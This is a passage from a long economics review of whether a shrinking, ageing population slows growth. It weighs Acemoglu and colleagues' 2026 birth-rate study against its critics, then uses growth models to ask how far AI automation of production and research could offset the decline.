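Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, study a model with this kind of decay. In the usual case, the stock of ideas shrinks along with the population. Le Van and colleagues write that technology can outpace a declining population, but under their formulas this only means that technology declines more slowly than the population. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, a population decline of 1% a year would eventually reduce output per person by about 0.33% a year, if knowledge decays faster than that.

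Small societies have lost technologies before. Kremer notes that the Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. He thinks such losses matter little for the world as a whole, and Jones suggests that modern ways of storing knowledge may prevent them. Written records help, but some knowledge is hard to write down, and people would have to keep practising it to preserve it.

### Shared costs and larger markets

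Geruso and Spears use the argument about ideas in a broader case against depopulation. They add that many useful things have fixed costs, which are the same however many people use them. A railway needs track whether it carries a thousand passengers or a million. With fewer passengers, each must pay more, and at some point nobody builds the line. The same applies to museums, films and treatments for rare diseases.

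Larger markets can also encourage research. Geruso and Spears cite a study by Acemoglu and Linn of drug development as the baby boomers reached middle age. For each 1% increase in the size of a drug's potential market, 4% more new drugs appeared. This is good evidence that companies develop what people will buy, but it concerns the choice between kinds of drugs, so it does not show that a world with fewer people would develop fewer drugs in total. Romer cites more direct evidence from Sokoloff, who found that patenting rose sharply in American counties in the early nineteenth century when a new canal or a deepened river gave them access to larger markets.

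Geruso and Spears care more about the world's population than any one country's because ideas cross borders. Immigration can help a country pay for its pensions, but it does not add anyone to the world's population. It may still lead to more ideas if people move to places where they are more inventive. Jones makes a similar point about cities, whose growth could delay stagnation even as the population declines.

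A smaller world could also put a larger share of its people to work on new ideas, but this has limits. Geruso and Spears point out that if half of a population of 1 billion worked on innovation, they would still produce less than a tenth of a population of 10 billion would. They also don't expect higher birth rates to speed up progress soon, since the benefits take at least a generation to arrive. They recommend more funding for research in the near term.

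## Whether scarce workers bring labour-saving technology

An employer who cannot find enough workers can pay more, produce less or find a way to do the work with fewer people. Some economists think the last response is strong enough to keep output per person rising as populations age and shrink. In Solow's model, a smaller workforce has more of the same machines per worker. These economists think a shortage of workers also leads firms to invent and buy better machines.

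### Expensive labour as a reason to invent

The idea goes back to Hicks, who argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that scarcity and prices shape what people invent. When labour becomes expensive, they look for ways to use less of it. In 1962, Habakkuk used this idea to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers took up labour-saving machines faster than British manufacturers, who had more workers to choose from. Allen later argued that Britain had industrialised first because its wages were high.

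However, scarce labour can discourage invention. In 2010 Acemoglu worked out when it encourages invention and when it discourages it. Suppose that a fruit-picking machine costs 50,000 dollars a year and replaces one worker. The machine loses money for growers at a wage of 40,000 dollars but saves them money at 60,000, so scarce labour can create a market for it by raising wages. Suppose instead that a program makes each office worker 10% more productive. It is worth as much as ten extra workers to a country with 100 office workers, but only eight to a country with 80. There is therefore less to gain from writing the program in the smaller country, unless the shortage raises the value of each worker by at least a quarter.

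Acemoglu's condition generalises these examples. Scarcity of workers speeds up technological progress if the technology is labour-saving, meaning that more of it reduces what an extra worker would add to output, and slows progress if the technology increases that amount.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, use this theory to ask what happens to total output when there are fewer young workers. For each 1% fall in their number, the percentage loss is

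young workers' share of income × (1 − a ÷ b)

Here *a* measures how much technology reduces the value of an extra worker, and *b* measures how quickly further technology becomes less useful. If young workers earn 40% of all income, losing a tenth of them directly reduces output by 4%. If *a* is half of *b*, new technology offsets half of this loss. If *a* and *b* are equal, output does not change, and if *a* is larger than *b*, output rises.

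In the model, a country can produce more with fewer workers because it starts with too little technology. Firms could have installed the same technology earlier, but they had too little reason to, because inventors receive only part of the benefit of their inventions. A labour shortage brings the amount of technology closer to the best level.

Automation must respond strongly to make up for all of the lost output. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an economy in which machines do some tasks and young workers do the rest. Suppose that machines do half of the tasks and produce four times as much in each as workers do. By their formulas, with capital fixed and the parameter for substitution between tasks set at one-half, extra automation makes up for only a third of the lost output.

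### Ageing and robots

Industrial robots are a good test of the theory because they mostly do manual work, such as welding, that younger and middle-aged people would otherwise do. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries and American regions whose populations aged faster adopted robots faster. The effect was especially large in industries that employ many younger and middle-aged workers. Older countries also tend to be richer, but wealth alone would not explain why the effect was larger in those industries.

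Other shortages had similar effects. Clemens, Lewis and Postel found that American farms turned to more mechanised methods after the government stopped admitting Mexican seasonal workers. Bergeaud, Chaniot and Malgouyres found that the French regions that lost the most soldiers in the First World War later produced more patents for labour-saving technology.

There is good evidence that firms respond to a shortage of workers by using more machines, but it is harder to show that the response is large enough to make up for the missing workers.

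### Seventy years of birth rates

Acemoglu and colleagues tried to measure the whole effect using the crude birth rate, the number of births per 100 people in a year. The world's rate fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025.

People often have fewer children as they get richer, so a simple comparison of birth rates and growth would be misleading. Acemoglu and colleagues instead related a country's birth rate in 1950 to its growth between 1970 and 2020. People born in 1950 reached working age around 1970, and events after 1970 cannot have changed how many were born. The study also allows for output per working-age adult in 1970 and for the numbers of adults aged 20 to 45 and 45 to 70. But if countries with low birth rates in 1950 also had better governments, for example, the estimated effect of the birth rate would include the benefits of better government.

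In the basic comparison of 107 countries, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26% (23 log points) higher output per working-age adult in 2020. That is 0.46 percentage points of extra growth a year for 50 years. In 1950, the United States had 1.6 fewer births per 100 people than Mexico. By this estimate, that gap explains about three-quarters of the difference in their growth since 1970.

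The study also compares 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents both live and work. Real weekly wages grew 15 log points more between 1960 and 2020 in zones with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940. This estimate is adjusted for the mix of ages, sexes, races and education levels, so it does not simply reflect a more experienced workforce.

Neither comparison showed a clear change in total output or total earnings. Seventy years after a country's birth rate was one point lower, it had about 25 log points fewer working-age adults, but its total output was about what a larger workforce would have produced. Solow's model cannot easily explain this, because even if the capital stock had not shrunk, the extra capital per worker would account for only about 10 of the 23 log points by which output per worker rose.

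The economics blogger Noah Smith objects that the study hardly uses output per person, which he considers the measure that matters. After a fall in births, output per person at first rises faster than output per working-age adult, then more slowly decades later.

### Patents, high-tech industries and productivity

If labour-saving technology explains these results, places with fewer births should have more of it. Acemoglu and colleagues found that high-tech goods made up a larger share of exports in countries with lower birth rates, starting about ten years after the smaller generation reached working age. In American commuting zones with lower birth rates, employment moved away from industries that spend the most on labour.

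The evidence from patents is weaker. In countries with one fewer birth per 100 people, the share of new patents that were in computing and communications was 10 percentage points higher 20 years later. For patents on automation, the category closest to the theory, the difference was 7 points, with a margin of error of 18 points either way. Patents also show only where people invent a technology, not where firms use it.

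Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by an extra 15 log points over 30 years in countries with one fewer birth per 100 people. This evidence is not independent of the main result. TFP covers whatever labour and capital do not explain, so it rises if a country has fewer workers and total output stays the same, unless capital has grown enough to make up the difference. The study also measured TFP separately for 60 American industries, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

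Acemoglu and colleagues also tested other explanations. Countries with lower birth rates did not have more women in work, as they might if smaller families freed women to take jobs. Their young adults did not have more years of schooling either. American commuting zones with lower birth rates did have more college graduates, but this explains only about 1.5 log points of the rise in wages. The move from farms to factories also explained little. These tests make the labour-saving explanation more plausible, but they cover only the alternatives that the data could measure.

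### War deaths and the difference between ageing and shrinking

Low birth rates make a population both older and smaller, so the main comparison cannot separate the effects of ageing and shrinking. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to separate them using deaths in the Second World War. Military deaths made populations smaller and older, because most of the dead were young men. Civilian deaths were spread across all ages, so they made populations smaller without changing their age mix much.

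Across 31 countries, losing 1% of the population to military deaths was associated with 9.1 log points higher output per person in 1985. Losing the same share to civilian deaths was associated with 3.6 log points lower output per person, though this estimate is not clearly different from zero. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a shortage of young workers raises output per person and that a smaller population by itself does not.

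The evidence is weak. The calculation controls for income in 1935 but not for bombing, occupation or postwar governments. The estimated effect of military deaths is also implausibly large, since it implies that a country that lost 5% of its population in military deaths would be 58% richer forty years later. In the 18 countries with good data on ages, the effect is half as large and no longer clearly different from zero.

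If the interpretation is right, ageing gives firms no new reason to automate once the age mix settles, because the shortage of young workers relative to older ones stops getting worse. But the population keeps shrinking, and the evidence from civilian deaths suggests that this decline lowers output per person.

### How much the result depends on the controls

The main results change with controls for other differences between places. The table shows the gain, in log points, that goes with one fewer birth per 100 people, with the 95% margin of error. The gain is in output per working-age adult for countries and in wages for commuting zones. The controls for countries are education, urbanisation and world region. The controls for commuting zones also include the shares of manufacturing and farming in employment.

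| Comparison | Basic estimate | With all controls | With a separate trend for each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, 1970–2020 | 23 ± 22 | 4 ± 24 | – |
| Countries, two 25-year periods | 22 ± 10 | 11 ± 12 | 9 ± 16 |
| Commuting zones, 1960–2020 | 15 ± 8 | 7 ± 4 | – |
| Commuting zones, two 30-year periods | 11 ± 4 | 8 ± 2 | 9 ± 5 |

NBER's summary for general readers, *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), calls the results robust to controls for education, urbanisation and regional trends. For countries over the full 50 years, the estimate stays between 17 and 21 log points when each control is added separately, but falls to 4 when all of them are added together.

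Smith regards this as a warning sign. Countries differ in many ways that nobody can measure well, and if the measured differences explain much of the result, the unmeasured ones may explain the rest. Smith points in particular to the study's omission of political and legal institutions, which Acemoglu has long argued are the main cause of prosperity.

The smaller estimate has a margin of 24 log points, so it is compatible with both a gain as large as the original 23 and a substantial loss. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that 107 countries are too few to separate so many influences. When countries are weighted by working-age population, the estimate for the two 25-year periods is 34 log points, or 32 with all controls. But China and India then dominate the result, and China's growth since the late 1970s owes much to market reforms.

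The finding on total output is just as uncertain. Smith notes that failing to find a fall does not show there was none. Over 50 years, the margin of error is about 27 log points either way, so total output could have fallen by as much as the workforce did. Over the two shorter periods, total output was 13 log points higher where birth rates were one point lower, with a margin of 12, but allowing for differences between world regions reduces this to 7, with a margin of 14. The country comparisons therefore give some reason to doubt that low birth rates have held back output per working-age adult, but they do not establish that low birth rates raised it.

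### Did talented people move to the same cities?

The American results hold up better when controls are added, but cities in the same country are not independent of each other. Smith notes that New York, Boston and San Francisco were among the places with few births in 1940 and fast wage growth later. After 1970, talented people moved to such cities, and software and biotechnology firms followed them. Wages there would then have risen faster for reasons unrelated to births. Holding education constant does not solve the problem, because two graduates can differ greatly in ability.

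Machines are also easy to move, so a company in Boston can patent a robot and install it in Gary, Indiana. Smith points out that the commuting zones where robots are most common include Detroit and Muncie, Indiana, which are not where we would expect to find them if labour scarcity led to automation.

Some of the study's figures fit Smith's explanation. If every commuting zone counts equally, the gain in wages between 1960 and 2020 falls from 15 log points to 5, so large cities account for most of it. Lower birth rates also reduced employment by only about 7% thirty years after the smaller generation reached working age, and that estimate is imprecise. A shortage of this size seems too small to raise wages by 11 log points through automation.

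However, birth rates show no relationship with wages before the smaller generations reach working age. The wage gain also remains when the analysis allows each commuting zone its own trend, which removes any advantage a city kept throughout. Neither check rules out an advantage that appeared after 1970, as Smith suggests one did. The wage result is better evidence than the country result, but it probably overstates the effect of births.

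### Is automation good for wages?

Smith sees a conflict with Acemoglu's earlier work. In 2017, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced wages in the American regions that used them most. In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP by less than 0.53% in total over ten years. If automation reduces wages and adds little to productivity, it cannot make up for an ageing workforce.

The findings on wages conflict less than they seem to. In the 2026 model, automation also reduces the value of an extra young worker, and the gains go to the owners of capital and to older, skilled workers. A shortage of workers can raise young workers' pay while automation offsets part of the increase. Robots could therefore reduce wages in a region with plenty of workers, even though a shortage and the automation that follows raise average wages elsewhere.

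The productivity estimates are harder to reconcile. In the 2026 study, one fewer birth per 100 people is associated with a TFP gain averaging about 5 log points a decade, almost ten times Acemoglu's upper estimate for AI. Unless future automation raises productivity more than Acemoglu predicted in 2024, it will help ageing countries less than past technology apparently did, and ageing will harm their economies more than the historical record suggests.

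### From fewer births to very few

Almost all of the study's evidence comes from populations that were still growing. A country with three births per 100 people instead of four grows more slowly, but it does not shrink. Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, argues that we can learn little from such comparisons about birth rates as low as South Korea's. Both 1.56 and 0.75 children per woman count as low fertility, but they lead to very different rates of decline. Few countries in the data had fertility near 1.56, and none had fertility near 0.75.

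A relationship that was steady in the past could therefore break down. Firms can automate as people retire if the workforce shrinks slowly, but they may close before they can adapt if it halves in a generation. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the coming changes, especially in China, are faster than anything in their data.

They repeated the analysis for countries that already had long lives and small families by 1990. One fewer birth per 100 people was still associated with 21 log points more output per working-age adult over 25 years, plus or minus 20. This suggests that the benefit was not limited to poor countries where birth rates fell from very high levels. But the study uses birth rates from 1950 and 1975, when most of these countries had larger families than they do now.

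The economists Klaus Prettner, Michael Kuhn and Alexander Ludwig assessed the study for Science Media Center Germany's *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum* (2026). They disagreed about how convincing the historical analysis is and were unsure whether the results apply to current changes in population. But they took the study as evidence that low birth rates do not have to cause economic losses.

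Prettner praised the methods and found it plausible that falling birth rates had not held back growth. Prettner added that earlier research had found several ways societies make up for having fewer children: more of the population works, smaller generations are better educated, and governments can spend more on useful infrastructure when they don't have to serve a growing population. Acemoglu and colleagues tested and rejected the first two explanations, so even economists who accept the main result may disagree about its cause.

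### Studies that find ageing slows growth

Several studies that looked directly at ageing, usually over shorter periods, reached the opposite conclusion. Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) compared American states from 1980 to 2010. Because people move to states with growing economies, the researchers used each state's earlier population to predict how fast it would age, and counted only that predicted part of the change. When the share of people aged 60 or over rose by 10%, output per person ended the decade about 5.5% lower than it would otherwise have been.

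Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result, then tested two changes to the method. Removing the controls for each state's mix of industries cut the loss from 5.5% to 0.3%. Keeping those controls but excluding Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC, cut it to about 3.5%, which was no longer clearly different from zero. Making both changes turned the estimate into a small gain.

This shows that the result is fragile, but ageing may still do harm. The estimated loss of 3.5% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so it is consistent with the original 5.5%. Controlling for industry is also reasonable, since a state that depends on oil or steel may grow or decline for reasons unrelated to age. When Acemoglu and colleagues added the same controls to their own comparison of commuting zones, the gain from one fewer birth per 100 people fell from 11 log points to 7, and to about 3 with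 their other controls. The results of both studies therefore depend on how researchers account for local industries.

Hayashi (2025) found that ageing reduces growth by slowing total factor productivity. The main analysis covers 52 countries where people had long lives and small families by 1990. Between 1990 and 2020, output per person grew about 0.36 percentage points a year more slowly where the ratio of people aged 50 to 79 to those aged 20 to 49 was 10% higher. The relationship was weaker across all countries. Smith concludes that lower birth rates may help countries where families are large but hurt those where they are already small.

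Acemoglu and colleagues object that Hayashi relates growth to the average level of the age ratio instead of to its change. When they used the change, the effect in the 52 countries became slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. By using the change, however, they assume part of what is in dispute, which is how ageing affects growth. If older workers simply produce less, growth depends on the change, because a country loses output while its workforce ages and growth recovers once the ratio settles. But Hayashi argues that younger workers do much of the research, so having fewer of them slows growth for as long as the shortage lasts. In that case growth depends on the level, as it does in the fully endogenous models.

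Some evidence supports the objection. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that younger workers are more likely to do manual jobs that compete with machines, which makes Hayashi's link to research less direct. Adding Hayashi's age ratio to the 2026 study also left its basic estimate for birth rates unchanged.

Smith also cites Aksoy and co-authors (2019), who found that low fertility and slow population growth went with slower economic growth in rich countries from 1970 to 2014. Like Maestas and co-authors, they addressed a somewhat different question from the 2026 study. That study's measure leaves out most of the economic burden of having more pensioners, especially since it counts people up to 70 as working-age. So ageing could reduce growth in output per person even where labour-saving technology makes workers more productive.

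### Why comparing countries cannot test the Empty Planet result

In models like those of Jones, ideas cross borders, so each country's growth depends on the number of people looking for ideas worldwide. So Acemoglu and colleagues go too far when they write that their findings are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth.

Suppose new ideas from around the world raise output per person by 1.5% a year everywhere. One country has few births and gains another 0.46% a year by adopting labour-saving machines, so it grows by 1.96% while its neighbour grows by 1.5%. If the world's population then shrinks and the growth from new ideas falls to 1%, the two countries grow by 1.46% and 1%. After 50 years, both are 22% poorer than they would have been without the slowdown, but the difference between their growth rates is still 0.46 percentage points.

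The study measures only that difference. Its equations include a separate term for each period, which removes whatever affects all countries alike, so a worldwide slowdown in ideas could not show up in the results. Comparing American cities does not solve this problem, because ideas move between them even more easily than between countries. Kremer's comparison of regions avoided it only because those regions had lost contact.

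Global data would not settle the question either, since the world's population grew throughout the period. The 2026 study and the Empty Planet result can both be right, because countries with fewer births may have adopted technology faster while a growing world population supplied more of it.

The same problem can make comparisons between countries understate how much a shortage of workers helps the world. If a shortage leads German engineers to design a better robot, factories in countries with many young people can buy it too, so both sides of the comparison gain. Such comparisons cannot show whether the worldwide effect of fewer births is good or bad.

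The theories also differ on what invention requires. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, developing new technology uses part of the economy's output, and the number of available researchers does not limit it. In Jones's models, ideas come from people. If Jones is right, scarce labour may lead researchers to switch to robots, but it does not create more researchers. Machines that replace factory workers could free some people for research, but only until everyone suited to research is doing it. After that, a shrinking population could keep up its research effort only with machines that help to find new ideas.

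## The case that AI can take the place of missing people

In most growth models, people both produce goods and services and find new ideas. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over some or all of both jobs. If machines could do everything production requires, output per person would rise even if nobody had another idea. If they could do enough of the research, new ideas would keep coming even as the population shrank. Economists disagree about how much of the work machines must do before growth stops depending on people, and about how soon machines will do that much.

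### Production as a set of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a set of tasks. A bakery has to mix the dough, bake it, carry the loaves to the shop and take the customers' money. In a model that Zeira published in 1998, people do each task until someone invents a machine for it, and from then on capital does it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write the result as

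Y = A K^α L^(1 − α)

Here Y is total output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is total factor productivity. This is Solow's model, except that α is now the share of tasks that machines do as well as capital's share of income.

The long-run growth rate of output per person is the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). If A improves by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks and by 2% when they do half. Automation speeds up growth because people invest part of any extra output in more machines, which now do more of the work. As in Solow's model, population growth does not affect the long-run growth rate, because A improves at a fixed rate.

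Zeira's model does not fit the historical record well. Machines have taken over more and more work since the Industrial Revolution, so according to the model, growth and capital's share of income should both have risen, but they were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) describes a process that could explain this. People invent new tasks at which they are better than machines, and if they do so as fast as machines take over old tasks, the share of tasks that machines do stays the same.

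### When machines can do every task

Suppose that machines can do everything, including building and repairing other machines. Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = BK

where B is the yearly output from each unit of capital. With Solow's saving rate s and depreciation rate δ, capital and total output both grow at

sB − δ

The formula no longer includes the size of the population. Unlike in Solow's model, each new machine that needs no workers adds as much output as the one before, so investment alone can keep the economy growing.

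If B is one-third, the capital stock is worth three years of output, close to the values in Solow's model. With a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5%, total output grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, output per person grows by 4.3%. After fifty years there are 39% fewer people, but the economy produces 5.3 times as much as today, or 8.7 times as much per person.

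In this model, a faster population decline makes the remaining people richer, because the machines produce the same total output for fewer people. Christiaans found that capital alone could produce unlimited growth only if the population shrinks faster than capital wears out. Full automation removes that condition. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several kinds of model and similarly concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then reproduce themselves.

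Growth would be faster still if the machines also improved. If B rises by 1.5% a year, total output grows by 4.8% a year at first. After 46 years B has doubled, and total output grows by 13% a year. The growth rate rises without limit, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I growth explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a certain date. No real economy can do that, so a Type II result means growth becomes extremely fast until something outside the model stops it.

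Like Solow's model, the formula leaves out land and natural resources. Output per person is only an average, and nearly all income would go to the owners of the machines. People who owned none would need another source of income.

### When machines look for ideas

Machines may take over much of research long before they can do every task in the economy. In Jones's models, research effort depends only on the number of people. Aghion and colleagues divide research into tasks as well. Machines already do some, such as sequencing genomes and solving equations, and people do the rest.

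A simple example shows what this could do for a shrinking population. Let research effort be

C^a × N^(1 − a)

where C is computing power, N is the population and a is the share of research tasks that computers do. Society spends a fixed share of total output on computing, and the computing power that a dollar buys rises by q a year.

If output per person grows at a rate g and the population shrinks at a rate η, total output grows at g − η. Spending on computing grows at the same rate, so computing power grows at q + g − η. Computers do a share a of the research and people do the rest, so research effort grows at

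a(q + g − η) − (1 − a)η = a(q + g) − η

In Jones's second model, where ideas get harder to find, output per person eventually grows at γ times the growth rate of research effort. So g = γ[a(q + g) − η], and solving for g gives

g = γ(aq − η) ÷ (1 − γa)

Growth therefore continues despite a shrinking population if aq is larger than η, that is, if cheaper computing adds more to research effort each year than the loss of people takes away. With γ at one-third, a at one-half, q at 10% and η at 1%, output per person grows by 1.6% a year forever. If aq is smaller than η, research effort eventually shrinks and the Empty Planet result holds again, although with a higher ceiling.

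The table shows the long-run growth of output per person for other values of a and η. Only γ comes from studies of actual research, so the table is an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Share of research tasks that computers do | Constant population | Population shrinks by 1% a year | Population shrinks by 3.4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
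| 75% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

Population decline slows growth even in the last row, where computers do all the research. People still make the goods in this example, so fewer people means less output to spend on computers.

The value of q matters as much as the share of tasks. If computers do half of the research and the population shrinks by 1% a year, growth drops from 1.6% to 0.6% when q is 5% and stops when q is 2%. But computing gets cheaper only because people and machines find better ways to design chips and write software. Treating q as fixed takes this progress as given, as Solow did with technical progress.

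Aghion and colleagues consider a different process, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. The researchers who are left can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If this multiplies the effective work of each researcher at a rate c, and λ is 1, the stock of ideas grows at

(c − η) ÷ β

where β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Growth continues if c is larger than η. Aghion and colleagues conclude that continuing automation might "obviate the role of population growth" in economic growth.

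However, someone has to pay for the machines that do these extra tasks, and in their model the supply of machines grows only as fast as total output. If c is 2% and η is 1%, that is fast enough only if β is below 0.5. Jones's case studies give values of 2 and 3, so even this favourable process needs better machines as well as more of them. With a β of 3, the machines must improve by about 1.7% a year, and the stock of ideas then grows by just 0.33% a year.

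### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

In the illustration, a thousand times as much computing power produces 32 times as much research effort with the same number of people. Many economists think this figure is far too high, because research and production both consist of steps that depend on one another.

Suppose developing a drug takes two years of analysis followed by eight years of trials. A computer that did the analysis instantly would shorten the process from ten years to eight, so a laboratory could develop 25% more drugs in the same time. An even better computer would add nothing, because the trials would still take eight years.

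Whole economies may face the same problem. In 1967, Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of the economy. Farms and factories now produce so much with so few people that their goods have become cheap, and people spend more of their income on services that are harder to speed up. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As a result, growth depends more and more on what Aghion and colleagues describe as "essential and yet hard to improve".

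The fastest computer of 2016 did more than 100 billion times as many operations a second as a British code-breaking machine of 1943, yet economic growth had not sped up. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that a modern desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

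Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks weak links. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of total output, while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − x))^(ε ÷ (1 − ε))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If ε is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. In the drug example, ε is 0.5 and x is 20%, so the formula gives the same 25% gain.

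Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (ε) is 0.5, infinitely productive machines for the tasks that software now does would raise total output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of output. Infinitely productive machines for that work would raise output by about 19% if ε is 0.3, their preferred value, but by 50% if it is 0.5 and by 238% if it is 0.75. The gain therefore depends heavily on ε, which economists cannot measure precisely.

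Weak links matter even more for research in a shrinking population. Benjamin Jones (2025), one of Aghion's co-authors, argues that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If computers do the tasks that account for half the cost of research, and ε is 0.5, even infinite computing power would only double research effort. A population shrinking by 1% a year would cancel this gain within 69 years, and research effort would keep falling. With the values used earlier for Jones's second model, output per person would still have a ceiling, but the doubling would raise it from 59% to 91% above today's level.

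For an economy with a shrinking population to keep growing, machines would have to take over more and more research tasks, not just get better at the ones they already do. Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from machines taking over tasks. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and to estimate when machines took over each one. If machines had done no more tasks in 2023 than in 1950, but had improved just as fast, the private economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. With an ε of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure is 57%. The exact numbers are uncertain because they rest on a language model's estimates, but the direction fits the theory that better machines add little when people still do the slow tasks.

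### Slow and fast versions of the future

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In the first scenario, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical rate, and growth in output per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed constant.

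In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches about 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The scenario starts in 2020 with 4.2% growth, twice the actual trend, so its dates are not predictions.

If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in both scenarios eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. The economy could still become much richer before that. By their formula, output would rise 3.6-fold if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and ε were 0.3. They suggest that tasks such as comforting a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten class may need people for at least several decades.

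Both scenarios assume that the population grows by 1% a year. This matters, because when the share of tasks that need people keeps falling but never reaches zero, output per person eventually grows at

Φn ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. More ideas raise output and lead to more automation, and both help people find further ideas. In the slow scenario Φ is 0.95, so the long-run growth rate is 19 times population growth. With a population that grows by 1% a year, growth would very slowly approach 19% a year. With a constant population it would fade towards zero, and a shrinking population could not sustain it at all.

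In the fast scenario, Φ is 2.06, which is above 1, so growth can explode even with a constant population. Automation at the computer industry's pace could therefore overturn the Empty Planet result, but automation that only continues past trends might not. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes in the slow scenario too, but a shrinking population might run short of new ideas before reaching that point.

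### Why some expect growth of 20% or more

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links, which economists consider a serious limit on growth. Those who expect fast growth can accept that slow tasks matter and argue that AI will soon do those tasks too. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), for example, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

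Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* introduces a review by Erdil and Besiroglu of the arguments for and against growth about ten times as fast as in today's richest economies. Under the formula for full automation, total output growth of 25% a year with a saving rate of 25% would require a B of 1.2, which means the average machine would have to produce its own cost in ten months instead of three years. If investment were that profitable, people might save more, and with a saving rate of 50% the machine could take twenty months to produce its own cost. Growth this fast is possible without any new ideas, but only if an automated economy can copy its own factories, power stations and computers several times faster than today's economy can.

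Research could supply better machines, but Trammell and Korinek note that automating research alone may not be enough. Suppose machines do all the research, people make all the goods, the population is constant, and β is 3. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more research machines. But the next 1% improvement takes 3% more research effort, so growth slows. By Aghion and colleagues' formulas, if machines do all the research, growth explodes only if they also do more than two-thirds of production tasks. If machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, that share must exceed three-quarters.

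Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find a much lower threshold. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they put it at 13% of tasks if machines do the same share in every part of the economy. Their model treats research on chips and software separately. The difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly for chips than in other fields, and better chips make every automated research task cheaper. Automating a task in chip research therefore does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods.

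Suppose that q in the earlier illustration is always ten times the growth rate of output per person, rather than fixed at 10%. Output per person grows by 1% a year at first, so q is 10%, and the population shrinks by 1% a year. If computers do half of the research tasks, research effort grows by 4.5% a year. With a β of 3, it needs to grow by only 3% to keep growth at 1%, so growth speeds up. Computing then improves faster, which speeds up growth even more. If computers do only a quarter of the tasks, research effort grows by just 1.75%, and growth fades away.

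Growth can still accelerate with a shrinking population if more than 36% of research tasks are automated, compared with 27% if the population is constant. These thresholds depend on the assumption that computing can replace people without limit. If the tasks that still need people severely limit overall progress, automating a fixed share of research would not be enough.

Davidson and colleagues also allow for bottlenecks and find that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Their simulation assumes that AI keeps progressing at its recent pace. In it, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. Jones and Tonetti also get infinite output in their fast scenario, but after about four decades.

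### Limits on research by machines

Even a large number of AI researchers might be slowed down because some research has to wait for other research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that more researchers help only if they can work on different useful problems at the same time. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. That may be reasonable when the number doubles every few decades, but not when it rises a thousandfold in a few years, since some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. The article still concludes that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

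Another limit is the supply of good ideas. New ideas may be harder to find because people have to learn more before they can add anything. AI could largely remove this obstacle, since it can absorb far more existing knowledge than any person. But if the easiest discoveries are gone, AI will face the same shortage. As Aghion and colleagues put it, AI may solve the problem "with the fishermen" without changing what is in the pond. Physics also limits progress in some fields. Computers have improved enormously, but the laws of thermodynamics cap the efficiency of power stations.

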